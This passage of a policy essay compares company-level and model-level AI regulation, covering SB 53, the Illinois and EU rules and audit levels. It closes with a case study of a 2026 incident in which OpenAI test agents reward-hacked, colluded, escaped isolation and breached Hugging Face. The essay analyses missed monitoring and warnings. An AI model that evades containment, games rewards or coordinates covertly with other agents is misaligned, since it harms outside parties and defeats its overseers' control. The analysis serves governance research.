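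A spending trigger meets one of Bommasani and colleagues' objections. They oppose general measures of company size partly because these would cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. A threshold based on AI research spending would leave those firms out, but it could still miss a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply.

### Two models that are dangerous only together

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case for entity-based requirements with dangers that do not come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal an algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to prevent both.

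In another of their examples, a developer has a powerful agent that can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks non-public knowledge about making biological threats. The developer also has a much weaker model that has some of that knowledge. Each seems acceptable on its own, the agent because it lacks the knowledge and the other model because it is weak. But someone who could use both might combine the weaker model's knowledge with the agent's skill.

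This is an emergent hazard in the sense used earlier, because separate tests of the two models would miss it. The size of the risk depends on who has access to each model and how well the developer monitors its staff, and an auditor of the company can ask about both.

However, the example would work equally well with two companies. If one sold access to the agent and another published the weaker model, an attacker could download the weaker model and connect it to the agent. The example shows that an assessor must look at both models together, whoever owns them. When one company owns both, governing that company is convenient because its management can restrict access to each.

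### Banks, medicines and AI developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators base many requirements for financial institutions on their size and other characteristics, partly because financial products change quickly. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts with the individual product. Once a medicine has shipped, its manufacturer usually cannot make it more dangerous.

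The comparison with banks fits AI that a developer runs on its own servers. The developer can retrain the model, relax a filter or dismiss the team that detects abuse, and any of these could make the same product riskier the next day. A model with published parameters is closer to the medicine, because its developer can no longer change the downloaded copies. Other people can, though, so their conduct matters as well as the developer's later conduct. Regulation of a product can also continue after it ships, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's contrast does not imply otherwise. In the United States, for example, health agencies collect reports of problems after vaccination.

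Finance offers a more exact way to decide when a risk calls for company-level rules. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), Borio, Claessens and Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, classify rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule limits a single activity on its own, for example by barring anyone from lending more than 80% of a home's value. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within one firm. Minimum capital rules are an example, because they compare how a bank funds itself with the riskiness of its lending.

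The combination of deposits and loans matters because a bank may take deposits that customers can withdraw tomorrow and lend the money for 30 years. Even if every loan is sound, the bank can fail when too many depositors ask for their money at once. A rule for loans alone or deposits alone would not prevent this.

Borio and colleagues conclude that activity-based rules suit cases where the activity itself causes the problem and a regulator can control it without considering the rest of the firm, while entity-based rules suit cases where a firm's failure would disrupt the activities it performs. They recommend combining the two where each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

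Their reasoning about financial stability can also help with AI. Discriminatory hiring is harmful whether a bank or a bakery does it, so a rule on hiring is enough to address it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a different risk, in which a developer uses a model with hidden dangerous goals to create new models or to monitor the company's cybersecurity. If one model did both jobs, the fault could spread to its successors and weaken the defense that should have caught it. A regulator would have to examine both uses together, so a company-level rule makes sense.

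The debates over AI and finance use the terms "entity-based" and "activity-based" somewhat differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a rule entity-based if the size of a company's AI research budget triggers it. Under Borio and colleagues' definition, a rule for Google that concerned only its AI research might be activity-based. A legislator who borrows from finance should therefore compare what the rules constrain rather than their labels.

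Financial regulators have not settled on one approach either. American regulators designated some nonbank firms as systemically important, which put them under stricter supervision. They then removed the designation from GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and moved toward activity-based rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) recounts and opposes this change. Another publication of the Bank for International Settlements, *Fintech regulation* (2021), likewise argues for more entity-based rules for large technology companies that enter finance. Finance offers useful reasons for company-level rules, but its history does not show that regulators consistently prefer them.

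### Splitting a company or moving the work

A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on research could try to escape a $1 billion threshold by splitting into two companies that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Labor law can treat nominally separate companies as a single employer, and banking regulators can treat companies under common control as one group. They add that evasion would probably be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

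This reply is convincing when the companies have the same owners, but weaker when work moves to an unrelated firm. IMF (2014) illustrates the general problem that rules for one type of firm miss an activity when it moves to another type of firm, while rules for one activity miss firms that switch to a different one. An AI developer could buy training data from ten independent suppliers, each far below the threshold. The purchases might count toward the developer's own spending, but a rule on staff screening would not cover the suppliers' employees, one of whom could tamper with the data.

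Legislators could answer this by requiring the covered developer to check its suppliers. The assessment would then extend beyond the company, but the company would still hold the duty.

### Dangers outside the large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan find under-inclusion a more troubling objection than evasion. Dangerous abilities may spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. If so, a law for companies that spend $1 billion a year would leave out most of the developers whose models pose this risk.

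They answer that such a law would still be necessary because the most advanced companies would continue to create distinctive risks. They concede that it might not be sufficient, and say they have no very good answer for everything behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure resistant to attack, which would probably require using frontier models for defense.

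Specialized models are a problem for organization-based regulation even before general abilities spread. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They acknowledge that a model trained on specialized data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. A small biology laboratory could build such a model with far less than a $1 billion budget, and the model would be nowhere near meeting the definition of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could use several triggers, including one for specific dangerous abilities. That trigger would have the same difficulties as other model-based triggers, but for a narrower group of models.

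Open models limit what even a perfect company-level rule can achieve. Suppose a large developer discovers and safely contains a dangerous ability, and a small company publishes a model with the same ability 12 months later. If rules for the large developer required it to report what it found, they would have given society a year's warning, which would be valuable for repairing software or preparing hospitals. But they would not have stopped the ability from becoming publicly available.

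### Hazards between companies

Several companies can also create a hazard that none of them creates alone, as when banks' trading agents all sell at once. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave some society-wide risks out of their audits, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Anthropic's explanation for revising its policy is an example of a problem between companies, because each developer's willingness to pause depends on what it expects its competitors to do. Even if an auditor found that every developer had behaved reasonably given its competitors, the industry might still be moving too fast for its safety research to keep up.

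Rules for individual firms can even make a shared problem worse. Borio and colleagues describe rules that require each investment fund to keep enough cash or easily sold assets to repay its investors. In a crisis, these rules can lead all the funds to hoard cash or sell assets together, which worsens market swings. An AI rule could have a similar effect. If every hospital had to switch off a model within an hour of learning of a serious fault, each would be acting prudently, but all the hospitals using the model would lose it at the same time.

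Financial regulators address risk to the whole system by setting some rules according to how much each firm contributes to it. Large, highly connected banks, for example, must hold extra capital. An AI regulator could similarly make particular companies responsible for acting on a hazard that belongs to the whole ecosystem. It could require a developer whose model serves 2,000 hospitals to maintain an older version for emergencies, without requiring the same of a developer whose model serves three.

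Brundage accepts that organizations are not the highest level of analysis. He wants to know how much of the world's computing power belongs to organizations that can make a sound case for their safety, and how much risk comes from the rest. Those figures would measure coverage, but not competition among the covered companies. A requirement binding all the main developers would do more to address competition, since none would fall behind the others by complying. Anthropic says that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. A single country could provide such governance only for developers it can regulate.

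### Who gains from a threshold

Critics of AI regulation often worry that it will benefit established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that new competitors cannot. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a high spending threshold would reduce this problem by exempting startups. This is plausible when the alternative is rules for every company that uses a hiring tool.

A spending threshold could still leave the largest developers with an advantage over those just above it. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year in research spending, and compliance costs $20 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 2% of the research budget for a company that spends $1 billion, but 0.1% for one that spends $20 billion. A growing company that spends $990 million pays nothing, so it has a reason to postpone its next $20 million of research. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits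 might be too burdensome even for larger companies, and that small startups unable to undergo them might decide not to launch products at all.

Duties that increase gradually with spending would reduce the jump. They could also be stricter for the largest developers than for their challengers, as capital rules are for the largest banks. Borio and colleagues consider this unequal treatment proper when the purpose is to protect the whole system, because a dominant firm's failure does more damage. The same could be true of an AI developer that thousands of businesses depend on. A law that treated every covered developer identically would be simpler, but it would give the largest ones the smallest burden relative to their size.

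## What laws and audits of AI companies examine

Legislators have already had to choose thresholds, and most of their rules combine more than one unit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers based on a property of a model, but how much they must do depends on a property of the company. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

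### California's two thresholds

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include companies under common control, so an owner could not avoid the revenue threshold by splitting the company in two.

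Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report can be short, covering things such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The definition of these incidents is so narrow that it can exclude serious harm to another company. The developer also may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

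Large developers have further duties, most of which concern the company. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models from theft, respond to incidents and manage risks from internal use. For each release, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

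SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when its developer makes it available to a third party, so using a model internally does not require a transparency report. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers cannot read them, though state officials can check whether a developer sends them.

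The law's duties apply company-wide, but they cover a limited range of dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If several banks' trading agents caused a crash by selling at once, the losses might be enormous, but ordinary selling would not fit any of these descriptions.

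Violations carry a fine of up to $1 million each, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish a transparency report would break the law without facing it. The fine is also small for the companies it covers. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million.

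### Three developers under three triggers

The table applies SB 53, the EU's compute threshold and Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative $1 billion spending threshold to three invented developers. All three offer their models in Europe.

| | Well-funded startup | Large technology company | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train its largest model | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
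| Revenue last year | $300 million | $40 billion | $60 million |
| Spending on relevant AI research last year | $1.4 billion | $2 billion | $150 million |
| SB 53 | Basic duties only | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU threshold of 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| $1 billion research threshold | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

California would not require any of these developers to publish a safety framework. The startup would have to publish one the year after its revenue passed $500 million, even if its models and security stayed the same. Until then, investors could fund a very capable model whose developer had only basic duties.

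The technology company is not a frontier developer under SB 53 because the law counts compute one model at a time. If the company trained ten models of the same size, it would use 6 × 10^26 operations in total and still not qualify. A spending threshold would include spending on all ten, so it is better suited to dangers that arise from a company's whole portfolio. Only the EU's lower threshold covers the small laboratory.

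Companies that modify other people's models mostly fall outside SB 53 too. A developer must count its own fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A firm could take a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, use another 10^22 to train it to comply with dangerous requests, and have no duties under this law.

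The California Legislature anticipated some of these problems, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favor simple measures such as compute and revenue over tests of dangerous capabilities.

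### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template, with closely matching definitions, thresholds and structure. New York's legislators originally passed an audit requirement too. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

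Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

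The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the signed law, requires an audit of the company's compliance with its duties, although DLA Piper (2026) describes such audits as audits of AI models. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out. An auditor could meet these requirements without testing any models.

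That version protects the auditor's independence in some ways. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably needed for the work, including unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and take no notes away. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

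The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, more explicitly covers both the company and the model. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must write a company-wide framework for managing systemic risk, setting out how the company will judge whether a risk is acceptable and who is responsible for managing it. The developer must then give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before putting that model on the market. The report gives the test results and explains why the company considers the model acceptable under its framework.

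Having both documents makes some failures easier to see. If a company promised in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model, but listed six days of outside testing in a model report, a regulator would notice the shortfall only by comparing the two.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. A developer that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks.

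### The White House Accord

The newest American commitments concern companies' internal arrangements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

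- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others and receives their reports

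The first layer examines models, and the other three examine whether the company's own checks can be trusted.

The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

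None of this is legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The Accord says that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. For now, a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment but not a fine. If it falsely announced that it had met one, it might violate California's SB 53, which forbids materially misleading statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk.

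| | About the company | About each model | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, internal-use summaries | Transparency report | None required, but the framework must describe the use of third parties | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No audit duty | Enacted |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Annual audit from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
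| EU Code of Practice | Safety and security framework | Model report to the AI Office | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | Voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties are enforceable |
| White House Accord | Internal team, board committee | Monitoring of capabilities and behavior | External auditor | Voluntary |

### How deep an audit can go

An audit can range from a few weeks of questions to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit justifies.

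The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each kind, auditors would examine models and systems, computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance, including who makes decisions and whether staff cut corners.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors may still miss |
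|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples and sophisticated fraud |
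| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring, and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody can take honesty for granted, such as checking whether American and Chinese developers are complying with an international agreement.

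At AAL-1, the recommended minimum, auditors examine one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an audit reveals relatively little about the company as a whole, and that some other fields would not consider it an audit.

AAL-2 extends to the company's practices, but auditors still work from samples. If a developer uses 40 systems internally and auditors examine eight at random, they have an 80% chance of missing a single system with its safeguards switched off. If the developer chooses the eight, it could leave that system out. Auditors at this level therefore have to assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

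The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, $1 million is 0.1% of that budget, and access is a bigger obstacle than money. Companies worry about showing trade secrets to outsiders, and qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's own premises.

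The Accord does not state what its auditors may see or how confident they must be in their conclusions. Its timetable leaves only 31 days between the deadline for hiring an auditor and the target date for the board committee to review compliance. A company that hired its auditor at the deadline could complete at best a short AAL-1 audit before the review. The minimum standards for controls are due the same day as the review, so the auditor might have little to measure the controls against.

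### Checks by the company's own staff

An internal audit avoids some access problems because employees can see confidential systems and keep monitoring them after outside auditors leave. An internal audit can examine a model, a system or the company's governance, and examining each would reveal different faults.

Suppose a developer lets an AI agent work on its internal code but forbids the agent to contact outside computers. In a model-level audit, auditors would give the agent tasks that it could finish faster by breaking this rule, and count how often it tried to break it. In a system-level audit, they would check whether the network blocks those attempts. In a governance-level audit, they would find out who can lift the block, whether that person has ever done so, and whether anyone reviewed the decision.

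If the agent tries to break the rule in one task out of 1,000 and performs 20,000 tasks a day, the network has to stop about 20 attempts a day. If an engineer can remove the block for a weekend to finish a project, that protection depends on the engineer's judgment, even though the model-level result might look reassuring and a network test might find every connection blocked. A governance audit could find this weakness, but it would not show how urgent the weakness is without data on how often the agent misbehaves. An internal team that did only one of the two tests or the audit would have a poor idea of the risk.

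Employees also depend on the managers whose work they examine. The Accord's fourth layer addresses this by having internal and external auditors report to independent board members. Illinois requires outside auditors to assess whether the people responsible for internal controls have real authority. Neither arrangement helps if the internal team never learns about a system, so computing records matter for internal audits as well.

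### Safety or paperwork

A complaint about OpenAI shows how a question about safety can become one about wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required safeguards against misconduct by the model, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

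OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It described the framework's wording as ambiguous and said it had meant the framework to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones.

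The disagreement matters legally because SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, so the Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court over it. A ruling on what the framework meant would not have settled whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI complied if its reading was correct, even if the missing safeguards would have been useful, and it broke the law if the Midas Project's reading was correct, even if the model never misbehaved.

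This kind of rule also rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises 40 hours of outside testing before each release and another promises "appropriate" testing. The first could face a fine for stopping at 35 hours, while the second could stop at five and argue that five was appropriate. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the new version need not be as strict as the old one.

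Illinois's audits will not fully solve this problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that they check whether companies meet their own standards. An auditor might have spotted the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework before the release and recommended clearer wording, but an auditor who finds that a company has kept a weak promise must still report compliance. Even a precise framework can omit something important, as Carlucci and colleagues found when they looked for the people responsible for pausing AI use.

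Common standards would give auditors clearer criteria to test against. In September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws. SB 813 addresses how third-party organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that auditing works best with a defined set of expectations, and called the laws a first step. The laws make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but the registry does not specify how safe a model has to be.

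Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests as well as confirm the company's. Their examples of possible findings show why both are needed. At AAL-1, auditors might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they might report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The first finding comes closer to measuring danger, but a skilled attacker might succeed where the auditors failed. The second is partly about paperwork, but the checks behind it would reveal whether the company had published only its most flattering results.

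Courts can also consider a developer's conduct more directly. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. To prove the first allegation, the state will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff and models did during testing, which a published framework cannot provide.

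## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, examined at each level

In July 2026, during internal security tests, AI agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately began to cooperate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. No person had told them to do so. Bonta announced an investigation into the incident before he sued.

### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the filters that normally block such work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

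METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, where they obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July and announced this the next day.

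METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. So although outsiders have checked much of the evidence about the agents' behavior, most of the evidence about OpenAI's management comes from OpenAI.

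### The model and its relatives

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Training had encouraged some of this, since reinforcement learning had rewarded some agents for results they reached by cheating. OpenAI later found that elaborate cheating and serious unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

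The choice of tasks made things worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so the agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a previously solved one.

A rule for models could have helped in May and June if it had required OpenAI to measure such behavior during training and intervene above a set level. OpenAI now plans to set such thresholds. But it discovered the trend afterwards, using monitors it had improved using what it knew about the incident, so developers following such a rule in April might have watched for the wrong behavior. SB 53's transparency report would not have helped, because the law requires it only when a developer releases a model, and OpenAI never intended to release the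 main model.

That model was a research prototype that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the attack. Both models were attempting the same tests with reduced safeguards, which could explain why both misbehaved. Their similar size is not evidence that one inherited its behavior from the other.

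Lineage mattered more during the cleanup. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models had stopped. On 25 July, OpenAI halted training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. A duty to keep a complete record of related models might have shortened the cleanup by several days, though it would not have prevented the break-in.

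A lineage rule could also protect later models. OpenAI now plans to test alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend, in internal models that serve as teachers for distillation. The subliminal-learning experiments suggest that this testing is worthwhile.

### A test with no customers

No public release had triggered a review of the prototype. Brundage predicts this weakness of release-based review when arguing from internal deployment. Rules for high-risk uses would not have covered the tests either, because OpenAI was using the models to measure their abilities.

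The setting nevertheless had a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that a safety rating for the model alone would miss most of the difference the setting makes.

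A rule could require developers to keep such protections on during internal tests, but it would need exceptions, because a filter that refuses hacking tasks would make a hacking test pointless. Instructing the model to stay within the test environment would interfere less with the test, and so would having a second model review risky actions before the first carries them out. To prevent this incident, the rule would have had to apply before the tests began.

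California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use might have given officials some warning, but only if OpenAI had assessed its research tests as a source of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a reporting duty like this gives a company a reason to make fewer or less thorough assessments if the duty covers only the assessments the company makes and the law sets no minimum for them.

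### Separate tests on shared infrastructure

OpenAI ran the tests as separate jobs, but the jobs relied on shared infrastructure. An engineer testing one agent in one job could not have seen what hundreds of agents would do once they found each other. OpenAI concluded that the agents achieved far more by sharing discoveries and computing power than any of them might have achieved alone.

This part of the hazard was emergent, but the incident was not strictly an interaction failure, because better tests of the individual parts could have found some of the causes. Many of OpenAI's agents were already trying to get around their limits, and some of the software around them had undiscovered flaws. The retailer's refund agent and fraud agent, by contrast, each did what their specifications required.

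An STPA analyst might have started from the constraint that no test may affect another, then mapped every service the tests shared, which would have shown that the tests were not fully separate. The analyst would still have had to consider that the agents might cooperate. This was plausible because OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks. OpenAI believes the unauthorized cooperation grew out of that training.

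Feedback was also missing, because OpenAI did not monitor these tests. It had automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write down while they work, but used them only for many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. A law with the same requirement would have been most useful between 8 and 11 July, when the agents were online but had not yet broken in.

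### Warnings inside the company

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others and noticed that agents were using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and the company opened a security incident the next day.

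The leaders responsible for that incident did not know that the agents had built up a way to communicate, or understand why it mattered. In STAMP's terms, their process model was wrong. They treated the problem as compromised infrastructure, so they repaired it and blocked the known weaknesses. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back online the next day.

Carlucci and colleagues had found that developers' published documents named nobody to pause or restrict AI use. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders confirmed on 27 June that the activity was real. If they had classed it among the most severe alerts and followed this rule, they would have paused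 the test two weeks before the break-in.

An auditor reviewing the safety framework that SB 53 requires could have checked in April whether anyone had authority to stop a test. That check would not have been enough, because on 27 June the staff considered stopping a test and decided not to. The auditor would also have needed to run a practice alert with the staff or examine how they had handled earlier alerts.

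OpenAI may have had the most chances to prevent the attack at the organizational level, but outsiders know least about that level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators' report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

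### What Hugging Face knew first

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The day after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach.

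The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July, when they compared evidence. Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its agents had been misbehaving. If both had been required to notify the same office promptly, officials might have connected the two cases on 16 July. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it would still have helped, because agents remained active in OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

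A shared reporting system could also show whether such incidents are common. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases after OpenAI did. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Companies that report voluntarily may look worse than those that stay silent, so the number of public cases doesn't reliably show which developers are safest.

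### Would better-aligned models have been enough?

A rival reading is that the model is the right unit to govern, because agents with better values would not have attacked anyone, however weak the controls around them. US congressman Ro Khanna takes a related view. He told Mission Local that reinforcement learning was "the exact issue that caused" the incident and that a federal institute should regulate it.

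Good evidence supports this reading. All four patterns that OpenAI identified concern how its models behaved, and it found signs of several of them in training. Some agents also discovered what the others were doing, judged it unethical and refused to join. If all the agents had refused, there would have been no attack. Better training would also protect a model wherever someone runs it, unlike securing a single test environment.

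But the refusals also show why certifying a model as safe is hard. Suppose 700 attackers came from 30,000 agents. An evaluator who examined 20 agents at random would miss all the attackers about 62% of the time. If better training made each agent 100 times less likely to attack, about seven would still take part. A few might be enough, since these agents shared what they learned and some abandoned their doubts when others urged them on.

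Developers test models partly because they do not yet know how the models will behave. If a test environment is safe only when the model inside it is well aligned, developers cannot safely use it to test alignment. The environment must be able to contain a badly behaved model, and the company must notice when containment fails.

Better alignment would probably have prevented the incident, which is a strong reason to have rules about training. Stopping the test on 27 June, keeping it stopped after 5 July or isolating the agents properly might also have prevented it, and the case for training rules does not make these measures unnecessary. OpenAI also decided which behavior to reward, which tasks to set and which protections to remove, so even the model's faults partly reflect the company's decisions.

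### Whether the law required a report

OpenAI had to notify California's Office of Emergency Services only if the event was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

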